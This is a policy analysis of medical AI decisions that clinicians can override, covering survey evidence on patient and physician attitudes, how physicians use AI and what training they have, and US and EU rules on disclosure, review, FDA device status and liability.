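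The power to override also makes the doctor accountable. If the woman faints, she can ask her doctor why the dose went up, and the doctor can change it and look for other patients with the same problem. This helps even if the doctor seldom catches errors in advance, but it helps much less if the doctor's name is on the prescription and they have never seen the case.

Average accuracy also gives a rare, severe error the same weight as a minor one. In the example with a = 0.83, r = 0.30 and f = 0.10, doctors fix 51 of every 1,000 answers and spoil 83, so accuracy falls. But if the errors they fix would mostly have put patients in the hospital, while the answers they spoil mostly mean another week with a rash, review can still reduce total harm. It does so if the average fixed error would have done more than about 1.6 times (83 divided by 51) as much harm as the average spoiled answer.

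That argument works only if doctors are good at catching the dangerous errors in particular. They may well be, since a tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a slightly wrong diagnosis. There is little direct evidence, because most researchers don't measure whether doctors catch these errors. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

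## How clinicians misjudge their patients and how they use AI

Clinicians have some control over whether patients encounter AI. A doctor who expects patients to object to AI that sets doses is unlikely to ask the clinic to buy it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 55% of physicians wanted a say before their practice adopted AI tools, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for adopting them. If these doctors underestimate what patients would accept, some patients may miss out on useful tools.

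### The clinicians' guess

Of the more than 1,000 primary care physicians in West Health and Gallup's second survey, 36% believed their patients were comfortable with AI decisions, compared with the 56% of patients who said they were. The 36% figure comes from Yesil; Owens and Bettelheim summarize both surveys without mentioning it. Vaidya also reports that patients are more open to AI decisions than providers assume, so the direction of the gap is better supported than its exact size.

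Yesil describes the physicians' question as being about "AI-driven decisions" and doesn't mention an override, though he may have shortened the wording. If Gallup left the override out of the physicians' version, the 20-point gap compares answers to two different questions. Patients were asked about AI that their provider could overrule, while physicians may have been thinking about AI that acts alone.

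According to the headline of Thompson's article, however, patients are "more comfortable than doctors" with AI-driven decisions. The 36% doesn't support that, because it describes what physicians think their patients feel. A physician could be comfortable with AI decisions and still expect patients to be uncomfortable with them.

Chance can't explain a 20-point gap. For two separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is

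margin = 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 5,330 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000)

which comes to about ±3.3 points, most of it from the smaller physician survey. Suppose only 3,000 patients had a recent primary care visit, and both surveys lost as much precision to weighting as Gallup's 2025 state survey did. The margin would still be only about ±6.3 points.

### Why the two percentages need not match

The 56% and 36% figures can differ even if every physician is perfectly informed, because the first is a share of patients describing their own feelings and the second is a share of physicians judging a whole group of people.

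The reported figures of 56% and 36% could both arise without any doctor being wrong. In a hypothetical group of 25 doctors, each has 100 patients and knows exactly how every one of them feels. Nine of the doctors have 72 comfortable patients each, and the other 16 have 47 each, so 1,400 of the 2,500 patients, or 56%, are comfortable. A pollster asks each doctor whether their patients are comfortable, and each says yes if more than half of them are. Nine of the 25 doctors, or 36%, say yes.

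Other assumptions give very different results, again with perfectly informed doctors:

| Comfortable patients per 100 | A doctor says yes if | Patients who are comfortable | Doctors who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for nine doctors, 47 for the other 16 | More than half are comfortable | 56% | 36% |
| 56 for every doctor | More than half are comfortable | 56% | 100% |
| 56 for every doctor | At least two thirds are comfortable | 56% | 0% |

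Identical percentages wouldn't prove that doctors understand their patients, either. If 56% of the doctors in the second row said yes, the two percentages would match, but the other 44% of the doctors would be wrong.

The first row is rather artificial, since it assumes that nearly two thirds of the doctors have patient groups in which just under half are comfortable. Comfort does vary with income, so doctors in rich and poor neighborhoods may well have patients with different views. But unless practices divide as the first row assumes, most doctors who know their patients' views and answer for the majority should say yes. The 36% is therefore decent evidence that physicians underestimate their patients' comfort, provided that Gallup told the physicians about the override, but it doesn't show by how much.

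If Gallup let physicians answer "don't know", the remaining 64% would include some who made no guess.

Gallup would do better to ask each physician how many of 100 typical patients would be comfortable, and then compare the average estimate directly with the patients' answers. The average estimate would be exactly 56 in every row of the table.

### Why clinicians might guess too low

One possible reason is that physicians have the public's general view of medical AI in mind. Most polls that don't mention an override make patients look reluctant. Pew found only 30% comfortable, and Handler and colleagues about a quarter. In a survey by United States of Care (2025), a health policy organization, only 17% of respondents described themselves as comfortable, while 27% were uncertain and 26% were concerned. (People could evidently choose more than one word, because the published shares add up to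 more than 100%.)

A physician who had read those polls could reasonably say that patients aren't comfortable, and by Pew's measure would be right. The physician would be wrong only about how much patients' answers change when a doctor can override the AI. This explanation assumes the least misjudgment by physicians, though there is no direct evidence that they follow such polls.

Physicians may also misjudge patients' attitudes toward AI because too few patients tell them about using it. In the AMA's survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Although 30% thought most of their patients were probably using it, only 8% said most of their patients disclosed it, which suggests that many physicians suspect patients use AI without telling them.

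Hearing from few patients would make physicians' guesses less reliable, but it wouldn't by itself make them this pessimistic. Suppose each physician hears from five patients, picked at random from a group in which 56% are comfortable with AI, and goes with the majority. About 61% of physicians would then conclude that most patients are comfortable, which is still much higher than 36%.

The result changes if worried patients are more likely to speak up. If patients who aren't comfortable are 1.7 times as likely to raise the subject as those who are, comfortable patients would make up about 43% of those a physician hears from, and only about 37% of physicians would hear mostly from comfortable patients. A fairly modest difference in who speaks up could produce almost exactly the reported figure. This explanation is plausible, since people have less reason to mention something they don't object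 to. But the AMA asked about patients who use AI, not patients who worry about it, so its results don't show whether worried patients speak up more.

Another explanation is that physicians project their own doubts onto patients, but the evidence for this is weaker than it might seem because physicians are fairly positive about AI overall. In the AMA's survey, 76% said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, 37% were more excited than concerned about its growing use in their work, and 40% were equally excited and concerned. Physicians also expected AI to help the patient-physician relationship more often than harm it.

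EMARKETER's *Physicians are more bullish on AI in healthcare than patients* reports on a survey by the health technology company Philips, in which 63% of American healthcare professionals but only 48% of patients were optimistic that AI could improve care. Doctors who assumed that patients shared their outlook would probably overestimate patients' optimism.

Physicians might still assume that patients share a more specific doubt of theirs, about AI that makes decisions. When patients use AI on their own, physicians are more cautious about tasks that call for medical judgment. In the AMA's survey, 49% would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret pathology results, such as a biopsy report, but most were happy for patients to ask AI about medications. These answers are only a rough guide to physicians' views of AI decisions that they could override.

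Gallup could test whether physicians project their own views onto patients by asking about their own comfort with AI decisions as well as their patients'. If physicians who disliked AI decisions gave much lower estimates of patient comfort than colleagues with similar patients, projection would be a likely cause.

A physician's impression also depends more on patients who visit often. A physician sees someone who comes six times a year six times, while a survey counts that person once. But frequent visitors are often older, and older people are slightly more comfortable with medical AI, so this should, if anything, have raised physicians' guesses of their patients' comfort.

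Yesil argues that health systems risk delaying beneficial tools because they misread patients' skepticism. That could happen, but assuming that every patient is comfortable wouldn't help much. If a doctor's patients resembled Gallup's respondents, that assumption would be wrong for 44% of them, while assuming that none were comfortable would be wrong for 56%. The doctor treating the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure would do better to ask her whether she is comfortable.

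### What clinicians use AI for

Physicians may doubt that patients want AI decisions, but Owens and Bettelheim report that 89% of the physicians in the Gallup survey had used an AI tool or chatbot for work in the past year. Their most common uses were finding information about medications (78%) and about symptoms or health conditions (76%). They had also used AI to review test results, scans or imaging (53%) and to write clinical notes (50%). Nearly half had used it to write patient instructions or visit summaries, or to record and transcribe appointments.

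In all of these uses, AI assists the doctor. Even in reviewing test results, the use closest to diagnosis, the doctor decides what the results mean. The survey therefore shows that physicians have plenty of experience with AI's suggestions, but not that they have experience supervising AI whose decisions take effect by default, which is what patients were asked to imagine.

The 89% also includes very light users. A physician who asked a chatbot one question in February counts the same as one who uses it for every patient. Other surveys measured different things:

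| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health-Gallup, released November 2026 | More than 1,000 primary care physicians | Any use for work in the past year | 89% |
| AMA, January–February 2026 | 1,692 physicians, of whom 1,342 answered this question | Currently using at least one of 17 listed applications | 72%, plus 9% who were uncertain |
| Doximity, two periods between March 2025 and January 2026 | 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties | Any use in practice; use at least daily | 54%; 37% |
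| Doximity, released 12 November 2026 | U.S. physicians | Daily use | More than half |
| Elation Health, late 2026 | Primary care clinicians | Daily use | 75% |

The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI, but that includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI applications their practice offered. The share who definitely used at least one was 72%, slightly less than double the 38% in 2023.

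Excluding the uncertain group also shows faster growth in use. The AMA's totals, which include that group, rose 15 points, from 66% in 2024 to 81% in 2026. Definite use rose 24 points, from 48% to 72%, as fewer physicians were unsure about what their practice had.

In the AMA's survey, only 17% of physicians said they currently used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarize medical research and standards of care. The 17% is far below the 53% in Gallup's survey who had used AI to review results or imaging. But a doctor who once asked a chatbot to explain an odd blood test would count toward Gallup's figure and might not describe that as using AI for diagnosis. Also, at least three quarters of the AMA's respondents worked outside primary care.

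Doximity, an online network for medical professionals, has AI tools of its own. Its earlier report, published in March, put daily AI use at 37% (Doximity, 2026), but that figure was already somewhat out of date because the report combined answers from two periods months apart. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that the newer survey found daily use among more than half of physicians. She writes that doctors increasingly use AI for clinical support, such as searching the medical literature, as well as for paperwork.

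That increase probably reflects real growth, but its size is uncertain. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) notes that the respondents to Doximity's earlier survey weren't representative of physicians in general. Doctors who are active on an online network may also be quicker to try new software.

The highest figure for daily use comes from Elation Health, which sells electronic record systems to primary care practices. Yesil (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent*, reports that daily use rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026. He attributes the rise to AI built into electronic records, which clinicians use to cope with administrative work. A doctor can use AI every day to draft notes without ever asking it for a diagnosis.

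### What the training figure implies

Only 20% of the physicians in Gallup's survey had received formal AI training. Since 89% had used AI for work, at least 69% had done so without formal training. By the same reasoning, at least 33% had used AI to review test results, scans or imaging without formal training.

The AMA reports that 73% of physicians have had at least some training, far more than Gallup's 20%. The difference is probably mostly due to what counted as training. The AMA asked how much training physicians had received from each of several sources, including employers, professional societies and AI companies, so a salesperson's short demonstration might count, although few people would call it formal training. Only 11% of those with any training, or about 8% of all physicians, had received "a lot" from any source. Gallup's figure falls between 8% and 73%, so the two surveys don't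 really conflict.

Whether doctors get training also seems to depend on where they work. When Owens and Bettelheim report the 20%, they single out physician groups and independent practices, apparently because training was rarer there. The AMA likewise found that training differed more by practice setting than by age. Employers were the most common source of training in the AMA's findings, and a doctor in a small practice may have no employer to arrange it.

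None of this shows that 80% of primary care physicians are unable to review AI decisions. Medical school prepares doctors to notice a wrong dose better than a course on chatbots does. AI training could still help, for example by teaching doctors that a wrong answer can come with a confident explanation.

The training figure doesn't show that the other 20% are good reviewers, either. A course on note-writing software would count as formal AI training but do little to help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis. Even relevant training has had mixed results in studies of doctors working with AI.

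Rock Health's *AI joins the primary care practice* describes a survey in which 81% of primary care physicians wanted more training to fully trust AI at work. But training that only increases their trust wouldn't teach them when to distrust AI.

Researchers could test whether a course helps doctors review AI decisions by randomly assigning some doctors to take it, then giving all of them the same AI decisions, some of which are wrong. A useful course would lead doctors to correct more of the errors without also changing more of the right decisions to wrong ones. Surveys of who has attended a course can't measure either effect.

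In the AMA's 2024 survey, about 41% of physicians weren't certain whether they used clinical tools that included AI. The AMA's more recent results suggest that share may well have fallen since. But a doctor who mistakes an AI's dose recommendation for a fixed rule in the record system won't think to ask what information the AI lacked.

Many doctors also ask AI about subjects outside their expertise, according to research that counted 556,200 doctors using it (Newsroom America, *Study*, 2026, summarizing a Harvard Gazette report). This is sensible, because a family doctor has more to learn from AI about a rare skin disease than about ordinary high blood pressure. But doctors are also least likely to recognize a wrong answer on subjects they know less about, however much AI training they have had.

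Clinics could make up for some of these weaknesses with clear rules, such as requiring a specialist to review AI decisions outside a doctor's field. But Yesil (2026) writes in *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* that physicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can write rules for it, and few of the physicians in Doximity's November survey had clear rules to follow.

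## What patients are told and what the law requires

Patients who are comfortable with AI decisions because their provider can override them have to trust that the provider can do so, unless someone tells them how their clinic uses AI. Few adults seem to have that information. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey in which only 16% of adults said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. Of the 16%, just 22% thought they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it, or about 3.5% of all adults.

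Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, contrasts the 16% with the 81% of physicians who use AI, according to the AMA. This probably exaggerates how much AI use patients miss, because the 81% includes some physicians who weren't sure, and a physician who asks AI to summarize a journal article hasn't used it in any particular patient's care. The 46% of patients who weren't sure are better evidence that patients lack information.

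In the same survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. The share who thought they should be told was 81% for diagnosis and for analyzing scans, 72% for taking notes during a visit, 64% for ordering refills and 56% for scheduling an appointment. Agreeing is easy, though, and the results don't show whether people would accept longer visits or more paperwork in exchange for being told.

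Many adults want a say in whether AI is used in their care, not just to be told about it. Pew Research Center found that 53% of adults thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. It also found that 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with what they had. Verasight's November 2025 poll, *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 54% wanted to give permission each time their health system used AI for purposes such as diagnosis, 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither.

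### When providers must tell patients

In California, the duty to tell patients about AI depends mainly on whether AI wrote the message. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or speech) to communicate with patients about their health. Under the California Legislature's *AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024), the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The duty applies to every such message, not only a patient's first, but not to messages about appointments or bills, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

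California law requires no disclaimer on an AI-generated message if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. So if a message about a patient's health has no disclaimer and the clinic obeys the law, either a person wrote it or a clinician read it. That is fairly close to what Gallup's respondents might want to know. But a commentary on LexBlog warns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and that clinics should keep the review from becoming a formality.

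AB 3030 also covers only what AI writes, so it doesn't require disclosure when AI chooses a dose and the doctor tells the patient about it in person. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) points out that the state's Medical Practice Act also doesn't require physicians to tell patients that they use AI.

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes must tell their patients. This includes using AI to recommend treatment based on the patient's record. The state can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a deliberate one, and practitioners who break the law three or more times can lose their license. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, requires providers to inform patients or their guardians about AI systems, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose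 use of AI under new state rules*.

The two states' disclosure rules would apply differently to the 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure. Suppose AI reads her record and recommends 20 milligrams of lisinopril. Her doctor agrees, then reads and sends an AI-drafted message about the new dose. In Texas the doctor must disclose the use of AI, but in California the doctor can leave it out. The doctor can override the AI in both states, but in California the woman may never learn that AI was involved.

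### The case for mandatory disclosure and the case against it

A patient who knows that AI recommended a dose can supply facts the AI may have lacked. The woman could mention that she fainted on a higher dose two years ago, or ask whether her doctor checked the kidney results. She could also refuse, which is hard if she doesn't know about the AI. Disclosure might improve oversight too, since a clinic that has to tell patients "no clinician has reviewed this" has a reason to arrange a review.

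Disclosure could make patients reject good advice. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, participants found identical advice slightly less reliable when a label mentioned AI. If a notice leads the woman not to take a helpful drug, it has harmed her. But keeping patients uninformed so that they'll comply is hard to reconcile with informed consent.

Disclosure also takes time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and takes 30 seconds to tell each one about AI will spend about 40 hours a year on it. As AI becomes part of ordinary record systems, notices could become so common that patients stop reading them, including the few important ones.

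The more serious objection is that a notice may not protect anyone. SB 1188 doesn't specify how physicians should disclose their use of AI, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*. A clinic might try to comply with one line on an intake form saying it "may use AI". The woman would learn nothing from this about her dose, who checked it or how to object.

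These objections are strongest against vague notices that appear everywhere. A message telling her that AI recommended the increase, that her own doctor approved it and that she can call to discuss it would be only slightly longer than the intake form's sentence and far more useful. Disclosure is easiest to justify where the patient may have information the AI lacks or a preference about the outcome. The case for disclosing AI's use in scheduling is weaker, though a majority would like to know about that too.

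### Laws that keep a clinician in charge

Health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and they may refuse if they consider it medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny or modify a request for that reason (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). AI can help with the review, but a human professional must decide whether care is necessary, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

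Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, write that a professional must also decide on approvals, but the clause about who may deny or modify care doesn't require this. Treating denials and approvals differently makes some sense, because a mistaken denial can deprive a patient of needed treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money.

SB 1120 gives patients more protection than an override would, because only a professional can make a denial. It also covers insurance claims, where Pew's respondents were least willing to accept AI. But it governs whether an insurer pays for the woman's treatment, not how her clinic chooses the dose.

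Texas's SB 1188 does apply to her treatment. It requires practitioners to disclose their use of diagnostic AI, stay within the scope of their license, and review all records that AI creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. But reviewing a record may not reveal a bad decision. A note can accurately state that the dose went from 10 to 20 milligrams without showing that the increase was a mistake. The law's section on AI also sets no deadline for the review, so any deadline would have to come from the board's standards.

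California legislators took up the same problem in 2026 with AB 1979, which they weakened before passing. The April version would have barred clinics from basing any clinical decision solely on the output of decision-support software. It would also have required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when approving a decision that relied on such output, according to the Medical Board of California's analysis. The July version required clinics only to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise judgment.

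Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) describes the law in nearly the same words as the July version. New California laws normally take effect the following January. The April version would have required doctors to use their judgment, but the final law only requires clinics to let them do so. Gallup likewise asked only about AI decisions that a doctor could override.

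California's new law also bars AI from independently performing functions legally reserved for licensed professionals, according to Azra Bihorac's article *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). A service that sends out prescriptions before any physician has seen them, as in the later phases of Utah's pilots, would probably be illegal there.

Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, cited evidence that biased AI makes clinicians less accurate and concluded that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". This evidence is a good reason not to let AI replace clinicians, but also a reason to doubt a law that relies so heavily on their judgment.

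The wording of the European Union's AI Act is closer to Gallup's. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output, but they don't have to check every case. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products, which should include most medical devices.

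### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The FDA considers whether a clinician can check a program's reasoning when it decides whether to regulate the program at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

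- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or treatment guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends 20 milligrams of lisinopril after reading the woman's chart could avoid being classed as a device. It could use a single blood pressure result, which counts as medical information, but a continuous stream of readings from a monitor counts as a signal and would make the program a device. Sending the new prescription to the pharmacy by default would also make it a device, because the program would then be replacing the doctor's judgment.

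The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also show when information about the patient is missing or unexpected. If the woman has had no recent kidney test, for example, her doctor should be able to see that the AI made its recommendation without one.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The FDA hasn't explained which decisions count as urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Increasing a patient's blood pressure medicine is presumably not urgent, but a doctor with 30 seconds for each message may have no more time to review the reasoning than an emergency room doctor.

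The 2026 guidance is also more lenient about single recommendations. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation as a device, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This avoids padding lists with bad options, but it also lets doctors accept a recommendation without having to choose between alternatives.

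The test is based on what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a program can pass even if doctors never open the explanation. Doctors who do read it may still make mistakes, as some did in the dermatology study when CORA showed them its sources. Software that fails the test counts as a device, which the FDA can still authorize even if it works without a clinician, as it did with the eye-screening system LumineticsCore.

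### Who is liable for a wrong decision

Suppose the woman faints on 20 milligrams, breaks her hip and sues. California doctors must treat patients with the skill and care that other reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances. Following an AI's recommendation doesn't excuse a doctor from that standard. Her doctor could be liable if a careful doctor would have noticed the earlier fainting in her record and kept the dose at 10 milligrams.

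The doctor could also be liable for overriding good advice. If the AI was right to raise the dose, but the doctor canceled the increase and the woman then had a stroke, a jury would have to decide whether a careful physician would have canceled it too. The jury would also decide whether the lower dose caused the stroke, which can be hard to prove.

She might also sue the clinic and the AI's developer. California already prohibits defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575*. A developer could still argue that the doctor's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the developer's responsibility. If a jury set damages at $500,000 and found the developer 60% to blame and the doctor 40%, the developer's share would be $300,000, but it would owe nothing if that defense succeeded. A court might well reject that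 defense, since it is easy to foresee that doctors will miss some errors.

The California Legislature's *AB 2575*, a separate bill, would have banned that defense but still let developers present evidence that others shared the blame. It would also have required clinics to tell staff that they were authorized to override AI. Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* reports that the bill would have protected staff from retaliation for doing so within their scope of practice.

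Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, and that he didn't discuss the liability provision in his veto message. AB 1979 preserves California clinicians' judgment, but they don't have the extra protection AB 2575 would have given them for overriding their employer's software.

The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* argues that the bill would have stopped hospitals from taking corrective action when a clinician wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert and harms a patient. The dermatology study suggests that the worry is realistic. But if a hospital disciplines staff for wrongly overriding AI and never for wrongly accepting its advice, staff will learn to accept it.

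Research on jurors suggests that lawsuits may push doctors in the same direction. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when AI had spotted the problem than when AI had missed it too. They sided with the patient less often if they were told how often the AI made mistakes. An earlier experiment on drug doses by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), found that doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting AI's advice when it recommended standard care, but rejecting advice to do something unusual gave no similar protection.

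A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could change a doctor's decision. Suppose a doctor who follows wrong advice has a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit, while one who overrides right advice has a 75% chance. If *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, the legal risk is 0.50*p* for following it and 0.75(1 − *p*) for overriding it. These risks are equal when *p* is 0.6. A doctor who thinks the AI is 55% likely to be wrong therefore faces less legal risk by following it, even though overriding it would be better for the patient, assuming both mistakes do equal harm.

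If jurors were harsher on doctors who follow wrong advice, doctors would instead be under pressure to override the AI. With the two percentages swapped, overriding would be safer for the doctor whenever *p* was above 0.4, and patients would lose some correct decisions. If the developer escaped liability through the superseding-cause defense, the doctor could have to pay more of the damages, which would add to this pressure. Doctors would have the best incentives if the legal risks of following wrong advice and overriding correct advice were proportional to the harm each does.

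### Whether any rule guarantees an override

The table compares the rules on whether a clinician must be able to override the AI, as Gallup assumed in its question, and whether a clinician must review each case.

| Rule | Must a clinician be able to override the AI? | Must a clinician look at each case? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Not covered | No, but unreviewed messages need a disclaimer |
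| California SB 1120 | A professional must make the decision to deny or modify coverage | Yes, before a denial or modification |
| California AB 1979 | Clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's judgment | Not explicitly |
| Texas SB 1188 | Not explicitly | Practitioners must review records that AI creates |
| FDA test | Yes, for software that avoids regulation as a device | No |
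| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply | No |

AB 1979 comes closest among the American rules on treatment. It should ensure that a Californian's doctor has the authority to reject the AI's recommendation, and its ban on AI independently performing licensed functions may rule out many of the AI decisions Gallup described. But it doesn't clearly require the doctor to examine the recommendation before the patient starts taking the medication, and the patient may not know that AI was involved.

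The Texas law gives patients more information and requires some review, but a practitioner could comply with a vague notice and a quick look at the record. Federal rules allow some AI to work without a clinician reviewing the case. For American patients, whether a doctor checks an AI decision before it takes effect therefore depends largely on how the clinic has set up its software, which few of them can know.
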